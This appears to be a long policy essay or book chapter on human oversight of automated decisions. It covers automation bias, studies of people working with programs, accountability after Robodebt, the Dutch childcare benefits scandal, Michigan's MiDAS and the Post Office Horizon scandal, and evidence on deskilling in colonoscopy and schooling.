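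Human review can fail to keep human judgment in the decision because of automation bias. A reviewer may miss a problem because the computer gave no warning, or follow a wrong recommendation when other evidence contradicts it. Training reduces this bias but does not remove it. In London, police checking matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they were. Green points out that agencies usually adopt a program because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check its predictions.

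He concludes that if an agency doesn't trust a program without frequent overrides, it should improve the program or stop using it. The agency should also have to publish evidence that its form of review works, and get public approval before it starts. This is good advice about a program that makes a lot of mistakes, but it works less well for rare facts, such as an assessor noticing that someone has left the gas on, because no agency will rebuild its formula for each one.

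### Deference and selective agreement

People can also agree with a computer because its output matches what they already believe. In three Dutch experiments published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc distinguished automation bias from selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Participants read a prediction of a teacher's performance and evidence that contradicted it. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert.

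In the first experiment, 605 participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. In the second, 904 participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither greater trust in the algorithm nor an effect of the teacher's ethnicity. The researchers suggest that a recent Dutch scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits had made officials more careful. Because this test for automation bias compares trust in algorithms with trust in experts, it would miss people who trust both too much, so the results don't show that people resist bad advice from computers.

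The European Commission's research centre tested whether professionals would correct a biased program. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 volunteers add up numbers and decide how much of a loan to repay. They then showed 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany 12 pairs of volunteers each and asked them to choose which person in each pair to hire or lend to. The professionals earned more if the person they chose did well. About a third decided alone, another third had advice from a program that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a program that favored men and Germans. The researchers warned this last group that relying on the program could lead them to discriminate.

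The professionals followed the biased program as often as the fair one, but neither closely. Even when a program graded one applicant clearly higher, they picked that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. But the advice still influenced them. Professionals who decided alone favored women, while this preference disappeared with the fair program and became a preference for men with the biased one.

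A high rate of disagreement is therefore poor evidence that review is working. Under some official guidance, reviewers who almost always agree with a computer count as rubber stamps, but these professionals disagreed often and still failed to remove the bias. EU Policy Lab (2025), which summarized the study for the Commission, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. Only a few euros were at stake, so people might take more care with a real applicant, though they might also feel less free to disagree. In interviews, 13 of the participants generally put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and they asked for better guidance on when to override.

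### People and programs working together

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments on how well people do with help from a program. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of them did better alone. The difference was about 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' *g* = −0.23), or 2.3 points on a test with a standard deviation of 10 points. The combination did better than either alone when people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

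Most of the AI in those experiments was older than today's language models. The same researchers have since built AI agents that find experiments with generative AI, extract the numbers and update the results. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.35).

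These averages combine very different results from different tasks, many of which are nothing like reviewing a benefits decision. The researchers checked only samples of 30 papers by hand at each stage, so the agents may have made mistakes that nobody noticed. The overall pattern is still plausible, because it matches the 2024 result and comes from almost entirely different experiments. It suggests that a good program would probably improve the decisions of Mrs Alder's assessor. If the program already decides better than the assessor, having her review its decisions could easily make them worse, unless she has information that the program lacks.

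Combinations of people and AI also did better when each handled different parts of a task. This doesn't prove that dividing the work caused the improvement, but Mrs Alder's agency could have the assessor observe and the program calculate.

### Child-protection screeners and bail judges

Two studies of real decisions reached nearly opposite conclusions about human reviewers. The more encouraging one comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, a program has given most reports a score from 1 to 20, based on the predicted risk that someone will report the family again or that the child will be removed from home. Reports with the highest predicted risk of removal are labeled "mandatory", and staff need a supervisor's approval to close them without an investigation.

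A fault fed the program some wrong data, such as zeros where a family had a record, so screeners sometimes saw the wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores screeners saw with the scores they should have seen. Screeners investigated 66 percent of all reports with the mandatory label, but 57 percent of those given the label by mistake.

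The screeners were better at noticing when a score was too low. Among reports with scores from 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 percent of the others. Social workers offered services to more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15 percent of the other investigated families in that range. This suggests the screeners had good reasons for their suspicions.

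The screeners still sent investigators to most of the families mistakenly given the mandatory label. A "correct" score here is the one the program would have produced from correct data, and could still be a bad prediction. The study therefore gives good evidence that reviewers can catch faulty data, but weaker evidence that they can improve on a forecast.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that most bail judges in a large American city could not improve on the program advising them. The program predicts whether defendants will miss court or commit a new crime, and recommends whether to release them. Like the New York bail study, the paper compared judges with the program at the same release rate. It used the records of more lenient judges to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved, which was possible because the court assigned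 cases almost at random.

The judges' overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the program, and nearly 70 percent did no better than random overrides would have. The 10 percent who did better than the program had about as much experience as their colleagues but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they said they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the less successful judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which somebody else had committed a serious violent crime while on release.

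The screeners' and judges' results probably differed largely because they were correcting different things. The screeners could find the program's factual errors by looking up a family's records. A judge who rejected a correctly calculated forecast could improve on it only by knowing something relevant that the program had left out, and most judges who thought they did were mistaken.

An agency could reserve overrides for its best reviewers, but it would need many decisions with known outcomes to identify them, since it could not have identified the best judges by their years of experience.

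### Doctors' signatures on insurance refusals

Reviewers need to read a case before they can improve the decision. In 2023 the news organizations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PXDX, a system at the US health insurer Cigna that checked tests and treatments against a list of those the company accepted for the patient's diagnosis. Company doctors could refuse to pay for anything not on the list, and could sign many refusals at once. According to internal records the reporters obtained, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

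Cigna disputed this account, saying that PXDX is a simple sorting tool that speeds up payments and is used after patients have received the care. If the figures are right, though, the doctors weren't exercising medical judgment on individual cases, because nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds. The figures don't show how many refusals were wrong. In March 2025, a federal judge in California let part of a lawsuit by patients go ahead, without deciding whether their allegations were true.

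In November 2023, the estates of two patients who had died sued another insurer, UnitedHealth, alleging that it used a program's estimates in place of doctors' judgment and disciplined employees who departed from the estimates. The program, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation center after leaving the hospital. UnitedHealth says the program is only a guide for planning care and doesn't make coverage decisions.

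The lawsuit also alleges that the program has an error rate of 90 percent, because patients won about nine in ten appeals, and that only about 0.2 percent of patients appeal. At those rates, 10,000 refusals would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and nobody would have checked the other 9,980. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate for all refusals could be much lower than 90 percent. The allegation is still serious, because almost all wrong refusals would stand.

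In February 2025, the court dismissed most of the claims but allowed the estates to argue that UnitedHealth had broken its contractual promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. A Senate subcommittee had reported in 2024 that the company's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9 percent in 2020 to 22.7 percent in 2022. These figures come from company records and don't show how much of the increase the software caused.

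Several governments have responded by requiring a clinician to decide. In February 2024, CMS told private insurers that run Medicare plans that they could not end a patient's care based only on a predicted length of stay. Since January 2025, California has allowed only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary. A 2025 Arizona law requires an insurer's medical director to personally review each such refusal and use independent medical judgment.

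These rules make it harder for an insurer to defend signing refusals in bulk, but they don't set a minimum time for each case. State laws also generally can't regulate coverage decisions by Medicare plans or by employers that pay their workers' medical costs directly. A law like California's would not have protected the two UnitedHealth patients, who were in Medicare plans.

In Medicare's WISeR trial, only the software's proposed refusals need a clinician's review. This makes sense if the aim is to protect patients, because the clinician can stop a refusal but can't overturn an approval. However, the clinician's employer earns a share of the savings, and the clinician sees only the documents the patient's doctor has sent. CMS could check whether clinicians are using their own judgment by counting how often they reject proposed refusals and by asking independent doctors to reexamine a sample.

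### What a reviewer needs

Time is the easiest requirement to measure. Reviewing 1,000 cases at ten minutes each takes 167 hours, and an agency that automated to save money will be tempted to allow reviewers less time. But De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research in which time pressure made people rely more on computers.

The reviewer also needs information that doesn't come from the program. The Allegheny screeners could consult the original call and the county's records, and had learned to make these decisions before the county adopted the program. Green mentions a promising technique in which reviewers write down a preliminary decision before seeing the computer's recommendation.

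Explanations from the program help less reliably. In the experiments Green cites, they sometimes made people trust wrong recommendations more. Vaccaro and colleagues found that AI improved people's performance more when it gave explanations. Both findings could be true, because an explanation that persuades people to follow a program will help when the program is right and hurt when it is wrong. Bruce Buchanan's manager would still need another way to check the program.

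Authority means that the reviewer can change the result. The Australian official who approves a home care level can't do this. In Allegheny County, screeners needed a supervisor's approval to close a mandatory case, but they still closed about a third of these cases.

Finally, the reviewer must not face a penalty for disagreeing, even an informal one. A judge who overrides an algorithm's recommendation, for example, has to take the blame for a mistake alone. Albright studied bail decisions in which judges received a recommendation in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, recommendations to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that adding the recommendations changed decisions even when the predictions stayed the same. Albright suggests that judges found it safer to be lenient when they could share the blame for a mistake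 with the algorithm.

More public attention doesn't necessarily keep human judgment in the decision. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a vote, judges facing a contested election became much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendations to jail high-risk defendants. Defendants' misconduct changed little, and the judges returned to their usual decisions soon after the vote.

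Even with all these protections, a reviewer may be bad at the job. An agency can test her by mixing files with known answers into her normal work, some with a wrong recommendation and some with a right one. It can then count how many wrong recommendations she corrects and how many right ones she mistakenly changes.

### The moral crumple zone

A reviewer who couldn't have prevented a mistake may still get the blame for it. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the human operator nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame in a similar way, which protects the technology and the organization behind it. One of her examples was the Air France plane that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand after the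 autopilot disconnected, and they received much of the blame.

Helen Nissenbaum had worried that people would use the computer as a scapegoat. Elish described the reverse, where a person is blamed for the computer's failure. In both cases, the managers who chose the system can escape blame.

Green gives an example from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a clearly wrong facial recognition match. The technology's suppliers blamed the officers, as did the police chief, who said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed". The detective and his commanding officer faced discipline. They deserved some of the blame, because they could have looked for other evidence. But the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time, and the department's leaders had decided to use it anyway.

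In a 2024 settlement, Detroit agreed that its police would no longer arrest anyone solely because of a facial recognition match. The rule gives officers a clearer duty and limits what their superiors can ask them to do with the software.

It is fair to blame an insurer's doctor for a careless refusal if the doctor had the patient's records, enough time and the freedom to disagree. If the insurer expects its doctors to sign refusals faster than they can read them, the managers who set that pace should answer for the results too.

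## Who answered when automated government decisions went wrong?

Courts and public inquiries have traced several failed government systems back to the managers, lawyers and ministers behind them. Their findings can be used to test the claim that automation leaves no one accountable. A recent opinion article in the Mail & Guardian, a South African newspaper, makes a version of this claim, in which the official points to the screen and the company that sold the software refuses liability. Australia's Robodebt scheme is the best-documented test because a Royal Commission, an inquiry that can demand documents and testimony, investigated it for ten months.

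### How Robodebt created false debts

Australian unemployment and student benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. From 2015, the Department of Human Services compared the earnings people had reported with the totals their employers had given the tax office. According to the commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), when a person didn't explain a mismatch, or simply agreed with the employer's total, a computer spread that total evenly over the period the employer had listed, which could be the whole financial year.

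Take a woman who earned A$26,000 in 13 fortnights of work, at A$2,000 a fortnight, and nothing in the other 13, when she lived on benefits. Averaging gives her 26,000 / 26 = A$1,000 in every fortnight. Suppose that the full benefit is A$550 a fortnight and that the department subtracts 50 cents for every dollar of earnings above A$100. (The real rules were slightly more complicated.) For the 13 fortnights on benefits, the figures are:

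| | What happened | What the computer assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | A$550 | A$100 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | A$7,150 | A$1,300 |

She received A$7,150 and was entitled to all of it. The computer calculates a debt of A$5,850, and a 10 percent penalty raises the bill to A$6,435.

Every figure in this calculation was correct. The mistake was to treat a yearly total as evidence of what she earned in a particular fortnight. The law used actual fortnightly income so that people would get help when they had little money coming in. Averaging does no harm to someone who earns the same amount all year, but people who move on and off benefits seldom have such steady earnings.

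### Who had to prove the debt

The department had compared its records with the tax office's for years. Before Robodebt, a mismatch only prompted an officer to look at the file, contact the person and, if necessary, ask the employer for details. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files for each financial year. The new plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three years, roughly 14 times as many as officers had reviewed for those years. The department wanted its staff to handle as few of them as possible.

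People who had received benefits now had to prove that they owed nothing, for periods up to five years earlier, although the department's own website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had closed, and others were unhelpful. The department deliberately left its compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would have to reply online. Letters went to old addresses, and in the 2015 pilots only about 40 percent of people made contact, so the department could expect averaging to decide most cases. Other people logged in and confirmed an accurate yearly total, without any warning that the computer would then average it.

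Under Robodebt, the Australian government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people (Mortgage Business) and collected over A$750 million from 381,000 of them (The New Daily, 2023). In Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026), Felicity de Somerville, a former nurse, describes losing A$11,500 from her bank account overnight in 2017, although she had agreed to a payment plan. She could not afford medical care for her daughter afterward. The Robodebt Royal Commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices (Community Legal Centres Australia, *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*).

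### Who knew that it was unlawful

The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, knew of the problem before the scheme began. Its lawyers warned in November 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law, according to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine. Its policy staff added that debts calculated this way might be wrong.

In February 2015 Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, received a briefing paper which said that the plan would need a change in the law. He agreed that officials should work on that change. But the proposal that went to Cabinet in March did not mention averaging and said that no legislation was required. It also falsely claimed that the department would go on assessing income as before. The Royal Commission did not find it credible that anyone closely involved thought the plan had really changed.

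APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) notes that the Robodebt scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept it going for almost three more years. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's office investigated the scheme and concluded in April 2017 that it complied with the law. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at the Department of Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation.

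A tribunal that reviews government decisions also rejected averaging in many cases, but each ruling settled only one person's debt, so the department could accept those rulings and keep averaging everyone else's income. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior legal advisers, told the department that parts of the process did not comply with the law. In November, five years after the department's lawyers first gave their warning, the government conceded a Federal Court case over one woman's debt and stopped raising debts based on averaging alone.

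Robodebt's central rule fits into one sentence, and several people saw what was wrong with it without looking at any code. This makes Robodebt a poor example of the danger Weizenbaum saw in programs that nobody understands. The people who saw the problem either lacked the power to stop the scheme or had that power and didn't use it.

### Who paid and who faced penalties

Taxpayers funded two settlements with the people the government had pursued. The New Daily values the first, reached in 2020, at A$1.2 billion. Most of that was money the government had wrongly taken or debts it agreed to cancel, and only A$112 million was compensation. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million after lawyers used evidence from the Royal Commission to reopen the case.

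Holding individuals to account was slower. The Royal Commission reported in July 2023 and sent a sealed chapter about six people to the anti-corruption commission, which decided in April 2024 not to investigate and announced this in June. According to IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won’t pursue Robodebt referrals*, the commission's reasons were that it was unlikely to find significant new evidence and had no power to impose a penalty. An inspector then found that the head of the commission had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six, and the commission had the decision reconsidered.

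The new investigation, which ended in March 2026, found that Wilson and Mark Withnell, a manager at the Department of Human Services, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Withnell had intentionally misled officials at the other department while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal. The commission cleared the other four, including Morrison, and blamed shortcomings in the departments for his failure to see that the advice was misleading. In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* (Morrison, 2026), the former minister welcomed the result as a rejection of key Royal Commission findings about him.

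The commission didn't refer Wilson or Withnell to prosecutors, because it lacked enough admissible evidence to prove a crime. Their key admissions and statements to its investigators are inadmissible in a criminal trial. An inquiry that can make officials talk may therefore explain a failure well but be poorly suited to punishing anyone for it.

The Public Service Commission, which enforces the code of conduct for officials, found in September 2024 that 12 current and former public servants had broken the code. The Canberra Times' *NACC won't investigate robodebt referrals* reports that departments could penalise only people who still worked there, with penalties ranging from reprimands and fines to demotions. Nobody has faced criminal charges, and the attorney-general told parliament in March 2026 that all the investigations were over.

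Accountability for Robodebt was partial. The government eventually explained the decision and repaid the money, but the people who made the decision suffered little. Responsibility was spread across many people, which Nissenbaum calls the problem of many hands, but this was mostly because officials passed papers to one another. The computer did little to hide who had done what.

### Australia's unfinished reform

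The Royal Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with plain-language explanations and clear ways to seek review, and a body to monitor and audit those decisions. Three ministers, Rowland, Gallagher and Plibersek, say in *Statement on the NACC's Operation Myrtleford report* that the government accepted all of the commission's recommendations, at least in principle. More than three years after the commission reported, Australia still had no such framework. The Attorney-General's Department closed a public consultation in January 2025, but by November 2026 it had not said when it would publish a draft law, according to Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (2026).

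Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill in September 2026. It would require agencies to assess the risks of automation, explain automated decisions to the people affected and keep a human accountable. It would also generally bar them from automating discretionary judgments, according to OPAX's summary, *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). The lower house was still considering the bill in November.

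Another bill, by contrast, allows computers in the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled people, to make "evaluative determinations". These include exercising discretion and making evaluative judgments, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner, said people would find it harder to get such decisions reviewed. Weisenberger (2026) reported in *Robodebt encore?* that the bill passed in August.

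Robodebt would have been unlawful even with permission to use a computer, because the law would still have required the use of actual fortnightly income. Someone in the disability scheme could also still argue that a computer applied the wrong test, but it would be harder to argue that it applied the right test badly, because there is much less to check in a judgment than in a calculation.

People also can't contest an automated decision if they don't know about it. In late 2025, Australia's information commissioner checked the websites of 23 agencies that the law allows to automate decisions. IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* reports that only four disclosed that they did so and none had published a policy on it. Publishing a list of automated decisions would need no new technology and cost very little.

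### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority demanded that tens of thousands of parents repay childcare benefits, often for trivial errors. From 2013 it used a model to score applications for the risk of mistakes or fraud. Not having Dutch nationality raised the score. The applications with the highest scores went to an official, who was not told why they had scored high.

People made the most damaging decisions in the Dutch childcare benefits case. The tax authority read the law as all or nothing, so a parent who had failed to pay a small part of the childcare costs could have to repay the whole year's benefit, sometimes tens of thousands of euros. Its staff also stopped payments to whole groups of parents who used the same childcare agency. The country's highest administrative court could have ended the all-or-nothing reading, but upheld it until October 2019. In 2017,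 the national ombudsman criticized the authority's handling of one group of cases. That same year Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the authority, wrote that it had acted wrongly in those cases and should compensate the parents, but her superiors did not follow her advice.

In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry blamed ministers, officials, judges and parliament itself. The cabinet resigned the next month, the most visible penalty in any of these cases. Mark Rutte returned as prime minister after the election, however, and prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation of the tax authority. The data protection regulator fined the authority €2.75 million for its use of nationality data, but this only moved money from one part of the state to another. Parents are entitled to at least €30,000 each, and the repair effort has cost billions of euros and gone on for years.

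### Michigan's false fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency started using a system called MiDAS in October 2013 and cut about a third of its staff. The system compared claimants' statements with employers' records to find discrepancies. When it found one, it sent the claimant an online questionnaire. Like Robodebt, it could create false discrepancies by spreading earnings evenly, in this case over the weeks of a quarter. Anyone who didn't answer the questionnaire within ten days could receive a fraud finding that no person had checked.

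People found to have committed fraud had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of four times the amount. An automated finding that someone had wrongly received $2,000 left her owing $10,000 before interest, and the state could take the money from her wages and tax refunds. Legislators had set the penalty, and managers had chosen to treat a failure to respond as evidence of an intention to cheat. The managers could also have stopped the system at any time by having someone read the cases.

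Michigan's unemployment agency stopped issuing fraud findings made solely by computer in 2015, after claimants had sued. The state later reviewed about 22,000 of these findings and reversed 93 percent. It repaid around $21 million, and in 2022 it agreed to a $20 million settlement after the state's highest court allowed claimants to seek damages for violations of their constitutional rights. The state moved the agency's director to another job in 2017, a mild penalty given how many findings were wrong.

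### The Post Office and the presumption that computers work

Horizon, the accounting system that Fujitsu ran for Britain's state-owned Post Office from 1999, recorded sales and cash at branches. Bugs sometimes made it show shortfalls that did not exist. The Post Office made the people who ran its branches make up the shortfalls. By 2015 it had prosecuted about 700 of these people, mostly for theft or false accounting, and some went to prison.

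English law made these prosecutions easier. Until 2000, prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed this requirement, and courts went back to presuming that a computer works unless there is evidence to the contrary. This presumption is useful when a motorist challenges a breath test without grounds, but branch operators couldn't easily find evidence against Horizon because they had no access to its error logs. Seema Misra, one of the operators, asked for more data about the system before her trial and didn't get it. A court sent her to prison in 2010, while she was pregnant.

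In July 2013 one of the Post Office's outside lawyers warned it that a Fujitsu engineer whose evidence had supported prosecutions had not disclosed bugs he knew about in Horizon, its accounting software. The Post Office stopped most new prosecutions but did not tell people already convicted about the warning. It kept defending Horizon until December 2019, when a High Court judge found that bugs had caused shortfalls in branch accounts. The 555 people who brought that case settled for £57.75 million, most of which went to the costs of suing. Parliament overturned hundreds of convictions in May 2024, some of them more than 20 years old, and by 2025 the government had paid over £1 billion in redress. Paula Vennells, the Post Office's former chief executive, lost a royal honor. In 2025 police were still investigating possible crimes by Post Office and Fujitsu staff and had charged nobody.

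In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption that computers work correctly. A sensible replacement would require anyone relying on a computer record to disclose the system's known faults, since a defendant can't be expected to discover them.

### South Africa's relief grant

In 2020, South Africa began paying people with almost no income a Social Relief of Distress grant, now worth R370 a month (about US$23). Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) describes how regulations made in 2022 limited applications to an online form, and appeals were online too. Software checked each applicant's bank account and government records, and in many cases its result decided the application. The software could count any bank deposit as income, even a loan or money the applicant received for someone else.

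The number of recipients fell from 16 million to 5.6 million, though the government put the target group at about 18.3 million. This fall let the government cut the grant's budget by billions of rands. It doesn't show how many refusals were mistakes, because the 2022 regulations also changed the income limit.

The ministers who made the regulations could have corrected them at any point, but the Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants had to sue in July 2023. In January 2025 the High Court declared several of the regulations unconstitutional, including those that authorized the automated bank and database checks. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal scheduled a hearing for August 2026. Until the appeal is decided, applicants bear most of the harm from any mistakes. The case challenges the regulations rather than the conduct of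 particular officials, so even a final victory may not lead to anyone being penalized.

### Was the computer to blame?

Officials and bad policy caused much of this harm, and perhaps the computers only increased its speed and scale. Robodebt best supports that explanation. In 2015, before the online system was ready, staff ran the scheme manually, and they also used employers' figures to raise a debt when someone didn't reply. A person took part in those cases, as Engin and colleagues want for decisions in their non-delegable core, but applying the rule by hand produced the same kind of false debts.

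In the Dutch scandal, too, the all-or-nothing rule would have ruined families even without a model, though the model affected whose applications officials examined. Horizon fits the explanation least well. Nobody at the Post Office chose a policy of inventing shortfalls, and an honest manager with a paper ledger would not have found any. Managers were at fault for prosecuting people based on Horizon's figures and for hiding what they knew about its bugs.

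Even if automation only made Robodebt faster and larger, that was a major effect. If each of the 866,857 cases had taken an officer three hours, the work would have occupied about 1,500 people for a year. The promised savings depended on avoiding that expense, so without a computer the department would probably have pursued far fewer people. Officers who had to telephone those people would also have heard the same explanation repeatedly, and some would have complained to their managers.

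Computers also made it cheap for agencies to wrongly put the burden of proof on the people they accused. An agency that must investigate before it accuses someone can accuse only as many people as it has the money to investigate. In Australia and Michigan, the agency could accuse thousands of people at almost no cost and wait for them to disprove it. Officials chose this approach. They could have programmed the same computers to drop any case that an employer hadn't confirmed.

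In these five cases, a determined inquiry could usually find out who had made the important decisions, but it took years and often needed a lawsuit or a change of government to get started. The cases do not show that the officials would have faced heavier penalties for the same failures in a paper-based system. Blaming automation for the lack of penalties would require comparing them with similar scandals that involved no computer.

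Computer records sometimes made the fault easier to prove. Because Robodebt had applied one rule to everyone, the government could not treat the false debts as isolated mistakes, and it had to refund all the debts based on averaging. Michigan could review thousands of findings and count the mistakes, which would have been much harder if hundreds of clerks had each decided in their own way. In the Horizon case, Fujitsu's logs of known errors helped convince the judge that the system was faulty, once the claimants' experts could examine them. The logs could not prove that the Post Office had known about the faults. That proof came from ordinary documents, such as the lawyer's advice of 2013.

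## Do professionals and citizens lose the ability to decide for themselves?

Suppose Mrs Alder's agency uses its formula for ten years, then loses a lawsuit and has to stop using it. The agency would need assessors who can still judge how much care a frail woman needs, and women like Mrs Alder would need to know how to argue with them. Two books from the 1970s predicted that people would lose abilities like these, though in different ways.

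### Lost practice and changed aims

Abbe Mowshowitz, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, published *The Conquest of Will* in 1976. In *Computers and Society in the Past Half Century*, Mowshowitz (2024) explained that he had meant the title to convey both that people use computers to bring disorder under control and that the same computers encroach on people's creative power.

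Mowshowitz described how this would happen in a lecture, *Computers and the Mechanization of Judgment* (Mowshowitz, 1977). He said that factory owners had split the craftsman's work into steps a machine could perform, and that large organizations were now doing the same to their managers' decisions. A few people at the top would set the goals, and everyone else would have a narrow technical task that might later become part of a program. He thought that people form their values by exercising judgment, so if they rarely have to make moral judgments, "the ability may atrophy".

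Mowshowitz also expected organizations to change their aims to suit their computers. Computers are good at keeping track of transactions, so a government that set out to reform welfare would end up catching fraud and standardizing reports. Caseworkers would have more clients and hardly any contact with them. He admitted that nobody had hard data on this yet, and that clients might become more likely to receive the benefits they were entitled to.

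Robodebt and Amsterdam's Smart Check fit his prediction about fraud quite well, since neither looked for people who were receiving too little. But this doesn't show that the computer changed anyone's aims. Australian ministers wanted savings before officials designed Robodebt, so officials may have designed it to meet that aim.

The political theorist Langdon Winner called this kind of change "reverse adaptation". According to Mars Hill Audio, he meant that people adjust their ends "to match the character of the available technical means". Mrs Alder's agency might start out wanting to keep frail people safe at home, but find that its software can count completed assessments and can't measure safety. After a few years it might judge itself by the number of assessments, even though nobody had decided to stop caring about safety.

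In *Autonomous Technology*, Winner (1977) doubted that more data would help people see such changes. He thought they had plenty of facts about technology but had lost their bearings. His prediction is hard to test because an agency that has changed its aims will probably also have changed how it measures success. Mowshowitz's prediction about lost practice is easier to test, because researchers can take the tool away and see what people can still do.

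### Colonoscopy without the program

In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study of how doctors at four Polish clinics performed colonoscopies without an adenoma-detection program after they had started using one. Sánchez reports that in the three months before the program was introduced, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations. In the three months afterward, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of the 648 examinations they did without it, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

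This is the best direct evidence of deskilling, but patients were not randomly assigned to the two periods, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for recorded differences, but three months of data on each side were too few to rule out a seasonal change or a longer trend.

A later trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in Norway. Each doctor worked without a detection program, then with one, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters, because this measure doesn't require a laboratory to confirm the type of growth.

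| Share of examinations with a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before the program | With the program | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors seem to have kept some of what they gained, but almost none of the improvement remained once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. Those examined in the last phase were older and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease, both of which make polyps more likely. Some of these doctors also did very few examinations in that phase, one of them only 14.

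The experienced doctors' results are reassuring but not conclusive. The confidence interval is consistent with a true fall from 28.3 to about 23 percent, which would be nearly as large as the Polish one. These doctors also found no more polyps with the program than without it, so they may have paid little attention to it and would then have had no strong reason to lose their skill.

The Polish doctors were still using their program on other patients when they did the unassisted examinations, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using theirs. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that deskilling may wear off once doctors stop using the program. They couldn't check this, because they didn't measure how the Norwegian doctors performed without the program while it was still in use. If they are right, deskilling is a risk mainly for hospitals that keep their program, because their doctors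 would have to work without it whenever it broke down.

The program may even help beginners. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who had trained with AI got better results when they later worked independently. But the study used past records of only six doctors, so a few talented trainees could account for the difference.

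### Practice and exams in mathematics

Students may have more to lose than experienced doctors, because they are still acquiring the ability. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran a randomized experiment with nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey, published in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. After teachers reviewed a mathematics topic, the students practiced on problems. One group had only their books and notes. A second could also use a plain chatbot built on GPT-4, and a third had a tutoring version that had been given the solutions and common mistakes and offered hints instead of answers. All the students then took an exam without help.

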